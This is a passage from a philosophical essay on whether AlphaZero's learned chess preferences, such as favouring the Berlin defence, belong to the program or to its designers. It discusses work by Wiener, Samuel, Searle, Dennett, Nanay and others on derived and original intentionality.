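The Berlin defence is a less secure example. Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero strongly preferred it in ordinary chess, and compare this with the human consensus that the Berlin is solid. The preference vanished in the game without castling, where White's main reply is illegal. With castling removed, the spread of the priors over the twenty half-moves after White's king's-pawn opening grew from the equivalent of 20 billion equally likely lines to 810 billion. The rule change explains why the Berlin disappeared but not why the program favoured it in the first place, since two of McGrath and colleagues' four runs did not favour it. Tomašev and colleagues describe one trained model for each set of rules, so some of the smaller differences between their variants may also be due to chance.

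### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn chess concepts from AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They published the full results in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The students were four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles.

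To find ideas worth teaching, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured with lines that the search rated worse. They looked for a small set of weights, w, that satisfied

w · a⁺ ≥ w · a⁻

at every step, where a⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers along the favoured line and a⁻ for those along a worse one. A weighted sum that stays higher along the favoured line may capture something that the plan is meant to increase, such as space. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

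The researchers wanted concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet mastered and could learn from examples, and this requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's answers to those puzzles, along with the lines it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

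| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of eleven puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that.

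The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of players who practised on other material, and they accept that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

Using the study to support Kasparov raises a further difficulty. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores would also have risen if the grandmasters had learned to imitate a taste. The examples are better evidence of knowledge than the scores are. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move beside Black's king, and only then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move creates a weakness that lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. Another strong engine could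 check both evaluations.

Schut and colleagues also discarded cases in which two lines had similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary. This was sensible for a study of knowledge, but it removed the cases most likely to reveal a preference that knowledge cannot explain.

### Moves of equal value

Chess has no chance or hidden information, and its drawing rules can bring every game to an end, so each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play on both sides. A move either keeps that result or makes it worse for the player. Perfect knowledge of chess would therefore sort the legal moves into at most three groups, but would not rank the moves within a group.

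Those groups are probably large. Most experts suspect that chess is a draw from the starting position, and the games generated by Tomašev and colleagues fit that suspicion. White scored 54.1 per cent in games from the end of training, 51.8 per cent at one second per move and 50.8 per cent at one minute per move. If the starting position is a draw, several of White's first moves presumably keep it a draw. Knowing the result of perfect play would then give no reason to prefer one of those moves to another.

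A defender of Kasparov can reply that AlphaZero's value estimate contains more than this. It predicts results between imperfect players, so it can rank two drawn positions by how difficult they are to play. Suppose every game after one move ends in a draw, while after another White wins 30 per cent of games and loses 10 per cent. The expected results are 0 and 0.20. AlphaZero learns to choose the second move, and its higher estimate for that move is correct.

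AlphaZero's style depends partly on chess itself and partly on how AlphaZero plays it. The imperfect players in its training are copies of AlphaZero, so the 0.20 depends on how often such a copy goes wrong in defence. Against a perfect defender, the second move would score no better than the first. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero trains to play optimally, unlike human players, who exploit an opponent's shortage of time or energy. But its estimates still reflect the weaknesses of one particular opponent.

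Even this reply fails in winning positions. The outcome signal is the same however long a win takes, so moves that win with certainty are exactly equal. Tomašev and colleagues studied a variant in which stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, counts as a win. AlphaZero ended 37.2 per cent of its decisive games this way, a figure they consider inflated because it would often stalemate the opponent when it could equally have given checkmate. In another variant, where players could capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen, mostly without any need and in positions it was already winning.

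No fact about the game makes stalemate better than checkmate when both win. If AlphaZero regularly chooses stalemate, that is therefore either a preference or an accident of how the program works. Its choices do not establish a preference, because Tomašev and colleagues do not compare the number of stalemating moves with the number of mating moves in those positions. If stalemating moves were more common, a program that picked winning moves at random would also stalemate often.

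An accidental origin would not settle the question either. The preferences in the Ruy Lopez were strong within each run, even if they began by chance. People also acquire lasting tastes by accident, from the food they grew up with or the first opening a teacher showed them.

### Whether an unfelt tendency is a preference

Suppose AlphaZero chooses stalemate more often than random selection would explain. It gives no sign of enjoying stalemate, and the outcome signal never marked stalemate as better. Whether this tendency is a preference depends on what a desire is.

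Many philosophers would allow the word "preferences" here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats a desire as a disposition to act. Someone who desires tea usually feels good about the thought of it, but this theory doesn't require the feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also questions whether beliefs and desires require dispositions to feel anything, and concludes that many accounts allow some AI systems to have both. Its examples are language agents, which are programs that store their beliefs and goals in ordinary language. AlphaZero stores no such representations, so the paper's doubt that feeling is required applies to it more readily than the paper's conclusion about beliefs and desires.

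Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, and holds that a state must involve consciousness to be about anything. On his view, if AlphaZero feels nothing, it doesn't prefer stalemate to checkmate or winning to losing. Timothy Schroeder instead identifies desires with the representations that drive learning by reward. The results of games drive AlphaZero's learning, so on his theory it might desire to win during training, but it would hardly desire stalemate.

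Another objection, which does not depend on consciousness, is that a disposition to act need not be a desire. A woman with a stutter may be disposed to stutter without wanting to. Many philosophers therefore hold that a creature desires something only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. AlphaZero's attacks on the king come close to meeting this condition, since it prepares them over many moves and by different means, such as advancing a rook's pawn in one game and sacrificing a piece in another. Researchers could test the stalemate habit in the same way by giving AlphaZero positions where it can checkmate at once or reach stalemate in a few extra moves, and seeing which it chooses. They could also look for cases where it accepts a slightly lower expected score to get the stalemate.

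AlphaZero's attacks on the king are flexible and persistent, as desires are, but a learned fact about chess and the aim of winning are enough to explain them. Any desire to attack would be instrumental, meaning that AlphaZero would want the attack only as a means to winning. The choices that no fact about chess can explain are mostly between equally good moves, and so far they look more like the stutter than like desires.

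## The argument that a program's goals are its programmers'

AlphaZero attacks kings because attacks help it win, and it plays to win because DeepMind's engineers set it up that way. One can argue from this that the preference for attack is ultimately the engineers'. This argument applies the derived-goal view, which holds that a program's goals are its programmers' goals. The view is much older than AlphaZero. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned by playing against itself, gave one of its clearest statements in 1960.

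### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His chief example was the checkers program developed at IBM.

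Wiener explained that a game-playing machine with fixed weights seems to its opponent to have a rigid "chess personality". A learning machine periodically works out which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses, then plays on with those weights. Its personality seems less rigid, and tricks that once beat it may no longer work. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, checkers machines could clearly outplay their programmers. People who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights they arrived at.

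Wiener worried mainly about control. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has acted. He imagined a learning machine that directs a war after training on war games. If the scoring of those games differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

In that example the machine still pursues the aim that people gave it, and the harm comes from a badly chosen score. Wiener's evidence shows that makers can fail to foresee or control what a learning machine does, but it doesn't settle whose purposes the machine serves. Something can behave unpredictably without having purposes of its own, as dice do.

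Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He denied that a machine has a will and insisted that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* prints the start of this passage with the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which show that Samuel named Wiener as the person he was disputing.

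Samuel knew that a program could outdo its author. In 1959 he had reported that his checkers program learned to play better than he did after eight or ten hours of machine time. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights while playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. If the adjusting version won, the copy took over its weights. The phrase "subsidiary intentions" covers results like these, which nobody wrote into the program but which it reached by following a written procedure. Samuel also anticipated programs that would revise their own rules for deriving subsidiary intentions, and machines that would design better machines. He maintained that none of this could begin until someone had instructed the machine how to proceed.

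Samuel's claim fits his own program better than it fits AlphaZero. He supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and he fixed the weight for having more pieces than the opponent to give the learning a direction. The program could learn how much to value a feature on the list, but it could not learn to value anything else or stop valuing pieces. AlphaZero had no such list. DeepMind's engineers did instruct it how to proceed, but the same instructions produced opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez when only the random seed differed.

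Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified. He also pointed out that Wiener had been calmer in 1952, when Wiener denied that the danger lay in any independent will of the machines and said that they would merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That view is close to Samuel's own, and the checkers results do not refute it.

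Samuel's slogan goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, and he asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. His point about teaching matters more for AlphaZero than his point about surprise. A pupil's way of playing chess may owe everything to a teacher and still be the pupil's own, so tracing a preference to its source does not by itself settle whose it is.

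### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Philosophers discuss borrowed purposes under the heading of intentionality, the property of being about or directed at something. The term covers more than intentions. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) gives the example of a belief about icebergs, which has intentionality, unlike an iceberg itself.

A written shopping list is about butter only because people who know what butter is write such lists and use them. Its intentionality is derived, because its meaning comes from a mind. The shopper's thought of butter does not seem to get its meaning from anyone else, and many philosophers say that it has original intentionality. John Searle, who used the distinction to argue against the idea of thinking computers, called original intentionality intrinsic. John Haugeland described the contrast by saying that computers, like books, mean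 only what people take them to mean, whereas genuine understanding has meaning in its own right. He did not fully endorse the contrast, and Daniel Dennett counts him among those who doubt that it is fundamental.

Searle added a third category for figures of speech. People say that a dry lawn is thirsty, or that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. He called this as-if intentionality and insisted that it is not intentionality at all. The number 20 on a thermostat's dial has derived intentionality because people use it to stand for a temperature. But if someone says that the thermostat wants the room to be warm, the wanting is only as-if. The last column of the table applies Searle's categories to AlphaZero.

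| Kind | Source of the aboutness | Everyday example | In AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The thing itself | A shopper's thought of butter | None, on Searle's view |
| Derived | A mind that made or uses the thing | A written shopping list | The input grid that stands for White's knights |
| As-if | None, only a manner of speaking | A thermostat that "wants" a warm room | "It is worried about its king" |

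Searle discussed chess computers in a 1999 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, two years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He imagined a man who knows nothing about chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in symbols that mean nothing to him, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins games, though he does not know that he is playing. Searle held that Deep Blue understands chess no better than this man, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

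With enormous patience, the man in the room could also carry out AlphaZero's calculations by hand without understanding anything about chess. The remark about Kasparov's real opponents is harder to apply to AlphaZero, because no person wrote the chess strategy in its rule book, which would consist mainly of millions of parameters set by training. Anyone who says that Stockfish really lost to DeepMind's engineers is already assuming that what AlphaZero learned belongs to those engineers.

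### The argument in steps

Dennett and Haugeland also discuss a chess computer, which they say has the "(artificial, derived) goal" of defeating its opponent, and perhaps of concealing what it "knows", but still seems to be a tool or a toy. They find this line of thought persuasive but say it is not really an argument. One can turn it into an argument as follows.

1. A program's states have a purpose only if some mind confers it on them.
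2. AlphaZero's designers conferred on it the aim of winning.
3. Whatever a program acquires in the service of a conferred aim has its purpose from the same source.

Therefore, AlphaZero's playing preferences are its designers'.

Premise 1 comes from Searle's side of the debate, and premise 3 generalises Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions. Premises 2 and 3 are enough to give the designers a claim on the preferences, and premise 1 rules out rival claims. Without it, a preference might have one purpose from the designers and another of its own. The conclusion means that if the program's preference for the Berlin defence has a purpose, that purpose is what the designers wanted. This could be true even if no one at DeepMind likes the Berlin.

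Self-play challenges premise 3. The argument hardly needs that premise for an engine with hand-written values, because people chose both the aim and the means. DeepMind's engineers chose AlphaZero's aim, but AlphaZero acquired its preferences from games it generated itself. Those preferences belong to the designers only if whoever owns an aim also owns means to it that they never considered.

Self-play does not undermine premise 2, because people wrote the rule that scores a win as +1, even though AlphaZero played its own games. It does not directly undermine premise 1 either, because that premise concerns what a purpose is, and no training result could refute it by itself. Premise 1 would be false if learning could itself give a state a purpose, as some philosophers believe. It would also lose much of its force if, as Dennett set out to show, human purposes were as derivative as a machine's.

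### Why a vending machine can make mistakes

The case for premise 1 is easiest to see in a simple device. Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a physical state, Q, which loosely means that a quarter has arrived. Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q, and that counts as a mistake. Physics alone does not make it a mistake, because the machine detects quarters, rather than quarters and certain discs, only because its designers, owners and users want quarters.

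Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from American quarter stock, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa has no meaning until someone sees a use for it.

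Whether a move by AlphaZero is a mistake depends on the program's purpose in the same way. Giving away a rook for nothing is a blunder if the program is supposed to win, but it may be a good move if someone is using the program to let a nervous beginner win.

The Panama case also suggests that people other than the designers can give a machine its purpose. Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to compare different rules of chess, and Schut and colleagues used it to teach grandmasters. By the same standard, AlphaZero's purpose was then research or teaching, whatever its purpose had been in 2017. A supporter of the derived-goal view could accept this and add users to premise 2, but the preferences would then belong partly to anyone who found a new use for the program.

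In *Evolution, error, and intentionality* (1987), Dennett recalls proposing the vending machine as a test case to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it irrelevant. Fodor said Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett agreed with Fodor about the machine, but he did not think people were any different.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

In his essay, Dennett asks readers to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to sleep in a chamber that keeps the body alive, and the chamber will need energy and protection for centuries. Nobody can be trusted to look after it for so long, so the sleeper builds it into a robot that can move about, find power and avoid danger.

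The owner cannot foresee what the robot will meet and cannot give it new orders while asleep. The robot must therefore assess its situation and work out its own subsidiary goals. It may have to compete or bargain for supplies with other sleepers' robots. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may be unwise. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting its owner.

Everything the robot does goes back to one person's wish to survive. If artifacts have only derived intentionality, all of the robot's plans derive from the owner, including plans the owner would have hated. Dennett then compares the robot with living things, whose bodies Richard Dawkins had described as survival machines for genes. Genes can't notice a predator or prepare for winter, but bodies that could do these things carried their genes into later generations. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality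 of minds and machines*, quotes Dennett's conclusion that people are in effect artifacts, and that "our intentionality is derived from the intentionality of our 'selfish' genes".

Samuel had thought such a conclusion absurd. In his reply to Wiener, he wrote that anyone who credits machines with a will must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action is mechanical. Dennett holds that human purposes have the same kind of origin as a robot's, but he does not call the will an illusion.

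If Dennett is right that human purposes are derived, they are still not the genes' purposes. People like sugar because the taste helped their ancestors find energy and leave descendants, but when someone who wants no children buys a cake, the wish for cake is still that person's own. A purpose can then be derived and still belong to whoever has it, so AlphaZero's preferences could derive from its designers without being the designers' preferences. Anyone who replies that human purposes are original, despite their evolutionary history, has to explain what the robot lacks.

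Unlike the robot, AlphaZero never chooses between projects, has nothing to protect and meets nothing except positions in a board game. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) repeats his earlier condition that an intentional system of any interest needs "a great deal of structural and processing complexity". One could accept what he says about the robot and still class AlphaZero with the vending machine. But Dennett sees no sharp boundary between the robot and the vending machine, only better and worse approximations to an ideal agent that always responds appropriately to new circumstances, and people fall short of that ideal too.

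### Selection without foresight

DeepMind's engineers had goals, but natural selection has none. If purposes must come from a mind, the robot would get its purposes from its owner, while people would not get theirs from anyone, and Dennett's comparison would fail.

Dennett grants that natural selection has no foresight. It preserves useful variations, but they do not appear because they would be useful. He replies that human engineers differ from selection only in degree. They range from dull, habit-bound engineers, who adopt a good solution if one happens to occur to them, to those with brilliant insights into the reasons for and against a design. He doubts that anyone can say how sensitive to reasons a designer must be before its purposes are real.

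This makes a stronger case that selection is clever than that it wants anything. Even a dull engineer can picture the finished machine and be disappointed when it fails, but selection can't. However, the objection that selection has no purposes is also a problem for premise 1. If the objection is right, and human purposes came from selection, then purposes have arisen at least once without a mind to confer them. The premise could still be true of programs, but its defenders would have to explain why brains are an exception.

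| | Survival robot | Human being | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shaped it | The owner's engineering | Natural selection | DeepMind's settings, then training |
| Original aim or function | Keep the owner alive | Pass on genes | Win games |
| What it acquired later | Projects of its own | Friendships, hobbies | Active pieces, attacks on the king |
| Did anyone foresee the original aim? | Yes | No | Yes |
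| Did the source foresee what came later? | No | No | No |

People foresaw and intended AlphaZero's aim, as they did the robot's. Its preferences arose in a way more like natural selection, since no picture of the resulting style guided its training. The designers' intentions therefore support premise 2, but they account for a preference about rooks on the sixth row only if premise 3 is also true.

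Nanay argues that Dennett's comparison can still work even though selection lacks foresight, as long as selection explains human intentionality in the way that a programmer's design explains a program's. He doubts that it does, partly because of an argument from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who regards selection as a purely negative force. Suppose that a mutation gives a sister an advantage over her brother. The brother dies, and the sister has a daughter with the same advantage. The daughter has it because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, and her uncle's death made no difference to that. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits when small changes accumulate, because earlier survivors affect which combinations can arise later.

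In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett was surprised that philosophers dismissed his comparison, since the biology behind it was "not even controversial": bodies are products of a process that tracks the interests of genes. Biologists accept this, but Sober and Neander disagree about whether selection explains why any individual has a trait, and the comparison may depend on the answer.

Sober's objection does not apply to AlphaZero's training, which repeatedly adjusted the parameters of one network rather than picking a winner from a large population of finished networks. Training therefore explains why that network came to have its preferences.

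Nanay also argues that a fact does not derive from everything that helps to explain it. His shirt was white partly because he had avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but the colour did not derive from his care. For a computer's intentionality to derive from its programmer, he says, the programmer's design must be sufficient to explain what the computer is for. A corkscrew meets this standard because its design explains why its function is to open bottles, even if it never opens one.

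He argues, using the heart as an example, that natural selection does not explain the functions of the human mind in this way. To explain what a person's heart is for by what ancestral hearts were selected to do, one must first have a reason to group all these organs as hearts. Grouping them by function makes the explanation circular. Grouping them by shape fails because hearts differ so much between species, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Grouping them by shared descent would put an eagle's wing in the same category as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

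Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which a person's is not. But his argument would also prevent selection from explaining why hearts are for pumping blood, a standard example of what selection explains. He adds that the argument does not show that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. He sees more promise in denying that computers' intentionality is derived at all, since some systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines. AlphaZero is a partial example, with a built-in search but no built-in judgement about chess.

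By Nanay's test, AlphaZero's aim of winning is derived, because DeepMind's design is sufficient to explain it, though not to explain why a particular run preferred the Berlin Defence. But Nanay distinguishes what a thing is for from what it actually does. A defender of the derived-goal view can therefore attribute the preference's existence to chance and its purpose to the design.

### Consciousness and biology

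Searle held that the robot lacks the biological power of brains to cause thoughts. In his view, running a program does not reproduce that power, just as a computer simulation of digestion does not digest a pizza. He also tied intentionality to consciousness, holding that a mental state can be about something only if its owner could, at least in principle, become conscious of it.

Searle holds that evolution explains how people came to have brains with this power, but that their thoughts don't borrow their meaning from evolution. Evolution also explains how people came to have stomachs, and nobody says that a stomach's digestion is borrowed. This is a serious objection to Dennett because it separates the history of a capacity from the meaning of the states the capacity produces.

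Dennett's reply uses the shopping list. Suppose the shopper leaves the paper at home and remembers the items instead, so that something in the shopper's brain now stores the word "butter". Dennett and Haugeland's article ends by claiming that whatever stores the word there has exactly the same status as ink on paper. In the longer passage that Nanay quotes, Dennett explains that the items get their meaning from their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

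This is plausible for a memory that the shopper is not using, since the trace in the brain then seems no more meaningful than the paper. It is less plausible when the shopper stands in front of a shelf and consciously thinks of butter, because that thought, unlike ink, does not seem to need a reader to be about butter. Dennett would say that his opponents have failed to justify this impression.

Dennett makes the same argument about a man named Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet just like Earth except that it has schmorses, animals that only trained biologists with special equipment can distinguish from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, he might falsely believe that it is a horse, or he might now have a true belief about a schmorse. Philosophers who accept original intentionality, including Searle and Fodor, hold that there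 is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that, as with the vending machine in Panama, how to describe Jones's state depends on its history and present use, and no deeper fact settles which belief he has.

One can agree with Dennett about schmorses and still think Jones differs from the vending machine. Jones's thought may not be definitely about one kind of animal rather than another, but it could still be about an animal without getting that meaning from anyone else. Dennett's case is good evidence that human thoughts are less definite than they seem, but weaker evidence that they have no original intentionality.

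If Searle is right, premise 1 survives, at least for programs that are not conscious, but this gives the derived-goal view only limited support. A state of such a program has derived intentionality if someone gave it a meaning, and otherwise only as-if intentionality. DeepMind's engineers decided that one input grid stands for White's knights and that +1 stands for a win. They did not decide that any pattern inside the network should stand for an exposed king, or that the program should give up pawns to expose one. Unless the purpose of winning extends to everything the program learned in order to win, its preference for such sacrifices is only as-if, and does not belong to the designers either.

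## Whether whoever sets the goal also owns the means learned to reach it

The derived-goal view depends on the principle that whatever a program acquires in pursuing an aim belongs to whoever gave it that aim. This is plausible in simple cases. If someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and the boiler starts at four in the morning, running the boiler is plausibly that person's goal too. The principle is harder to apply when there are many ways to reach an aim and the program settles on one that nobody had considered.

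### From winning to d2-d3

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) use AlphaZero to argue that a machine can learn new beliefs by itself but cannot acquire new desires in the same way. A new desire has to come from a desire the machine already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* defines a desire for something as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On this account, beliefs and desires differ in how an agent can acquire them. Someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking cannot make anyone want rain. People want rain only if they already want something connected with it, such as a good harvest.

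On this account, AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces into a winning position. Given what it believes about the board, that desire can produce a narrower one, such as the desire to play d2-d3, which moves the pawn in front of White's queen one square. The desire to play d2-d3 cannot in turn produce a desire to win. AlphaZero also doesn't want to win chess matches in general. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a program with such narrow desires will not become a general agent by its own efforts.

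Even if every desire AlphaZero has descends from one its programmers supplied, that does not establish the derived-goal view, because a desire need not belong to whatever it descends from. A wish for cake, for example, does not belong to the genes behind it. By the paper's definition, AlphaZero is the one disposed to play d2-d3, and no engineer at DeepMind need share that disposition. Jebari and Lundborg also call selection pressure a kind of "programmer", so the outside influence in their account need not be anyone who could own a desire.

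### Reasoning from a wish and being changed by training

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that Jebari and Lundborg conflate two ways of getting a desire. An agent can reason from an old desire to a new one, as when someone who wants to catch a train comes to want a taxi. An agent can also gain a desire because something modifies it. If desires could come only from earlier desires, no agent could have a first one. A program that learns the video game StarCraft may start with random parameters and no desires, and end up wanting to win because an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, has changed it.

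Jebari and Lundborg can answer that the first desire comes from an outside influence, which their account allows. But they also hold that desires "can only be reinforced from within". Training changes a program according to the results of its games, so they must either deny that training creates desires or treat training as an outside influence. If they treat it as an outside influence, a new desire can have whatever content training produces, even if it doesn't follow from an earlier desire.

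AlphaZero acquires its tendencies in both of the ways Ngo describes. Its search uses the actual result whenever it reaches the end of a game, so even an untrained AlphaZero would usually find a checkmate in one move. Unlike in the StarCraft example, then, the engineers built in a rudimentary pursuit of winning before any learning. When the trained program searches and chooses d2-d3, it does something like reasoning from that aim.

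The aim of winning cannot explain AlphaZero's opening preferences. If 3...a6 and the Berlin defence give Black equal chances against the Ruy Lopez, that aim is a reason to play one of them but not to prefer one over the other. A network that strongly prefers the Berlin does so because training changed its move prior, the probability it assigns to each move before searching.

Whether the change came from outside depends partly on how one describes the trained program and its optimiser. Ngo points out that one can treat them as two things or as parts of a single system, and on the second description the change came from within.

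### Popa on human goals

The philosopher Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the designers a stronger claim. She accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they are distinct from their environment and act in it on their own, according to a goal or norm. An animal's goals are survival and reproduction, even if it cannot represent them, whereas an AI system's goals come from the problems that people want it to solve. Popa concludes that such a goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system and "does not belong to the AI itself", and that the system would not count as an agent without their goals.

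Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the software may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that nobody can fully explain this caution by how the software works. The caution makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help.

Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody fully controls what they learn to do. He gives the example of a Mars rover that learns its own ways of exploring and might fall into a hole. Popa replies that the fall would defeat the goal people gave the rover, and that its designers and engineers would most likely accept responsibility and improve the design.

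This is a good argument about the aim of winning, but it does not extend to everything learned to achieve that aim. Popa grants that AI systems may set their own sub-goals, and she does not argue that these belong to the designers. People can also be responsible for an outcome they did not want. Parents may pay for a window that their child broke, even though it was the child who wanted to throw the ball.

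Her approach also makes winning at chess less fundamental than it seems. DeepMind built AlphaZero to show that one method could master several games, so winning at chess was a means to that end. The choice between two replies to the Ruy Lopez is even less directly connected to what the researchers wanted.

### The same intentions and opposite openings

McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs, which offer a direct test of whether the designers' intentions determine what a program comes to prefer.

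1. If the designers' intentions fix the content of a learned preference, then runs with the same intentions and settings should produce the same preference.
2. The four runs had the same intentions and settings, but two networks came to prefer 3...a6 and two the Berlin.

Therefore, the designers' intentions do not fix the content of this preference.

The goal that the engineers wrote down makes this more precise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, represent a goal as an ordering of histories, which are records of what an agent observed and did. They write A ≻ B when someone prefers A to B, and A ∼ B when someone is indifferent between them. AlphaZero's outcome signal gives the ordering

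any win ≻ any draw ≻ any loss

and it makes any two wins equal, as well as any two draws or any two losses.

Bowling and colleagues also apply the ordering to probabilities. Suppose that Black wins 10 per cent of games, draws 75 per cent and loses 15 per cent after either 3...a6 or the Berlin. The expected result is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 in both cases, so the engineers' goal ranks the two replies equally. Yet each of the four networks favoured one reply over the other by more than ten to one. If the replies are equally good, the networks have a strong preference that the engineers' goal does not specify.

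*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes agents that pursue their own preferences from learners that pursue a designer's. When AlphaZero tries to win, it is pursuing its designers' preference. But in this framework, the designer's preferences are the ones that define the goal, and the habits a learner later develops do not become the designer's just because they serve that goal.

The argument also affects what "AlphaZero's preference" can mean. The same program can produce networks with different preferences, so if the preference for the Berlin Defence that Tomašev and colleagues reported belongs to a system, it must belong to the particular network they trained.

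### Necessary and accidental means

The argument from seeds applies only to preferences that differ between runs. If a preference appears in every run, such as the preference for the two main replies over all others, the engineers' aim and the rules of chess may together be enough to determine it.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats advanced AI systems as artefacts, whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. Once an artefact has such an end, certain means become necessary to reach it, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. Fourie distinguishes these means from behaviour that the end does not entail, which arises by accident when separate causes happen to meet.

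Fourie has in mind tendencies such as acquiring resources, but the distinction also applies to chess. Anyone who wants to win has to protect their king and needs a sound reply to the Ruy Lopez, though they don't have to prefer the Berlin to 3...a6. A defender of the derived-goal view could therefore keep the principle for necessary means and drop it for accidental ones.

Programs that learn by self-play often arrive at their means by accident. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) studied a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. Programs from different training runs could reach similar final scores with very different conventions. For example, some used a hint about a card's number to show that a card in one position was safe to play, while others used it for a different position.

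*PopGen* (2026) describes a task in which pairs of simulated agents could meet at any of four landmarks. Each trained policy settled on one landmark. Across five groups of four policies trained from different seeds, each group covered 2.8 landmarks on average. Four independent choices with equal odds for each landmark would cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7. The policies' choices therefore varied across seeds much as random choices would, though five groups are too few to rule out a bias towards one landmark.

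Other experiments found less variation. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that five training runs agreed on the common conventions and differed greatly only in categories that made up less than 1 per cent of plays. The Ruy Lopez, by contrast, is among the most popular openings in human chess.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five independent runs and found that they succeeded about as often with each other as with copies of themselves. This rules out conventions that work only with a familiar partner, but the test would not detect a difference like the one in the Ruy Lopez, because two AlphaZero networks with opposite opening preferences can play each other without difficulty.

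### Bosses and coaches who ask only for results

A defender of the derived-goal view can reply that the engineers' intention covered the Berlin. They wanted whatever wins, and a general intention can include means that nobody foresaw. They also knew that training would involve random numbers, and they accepted the result.

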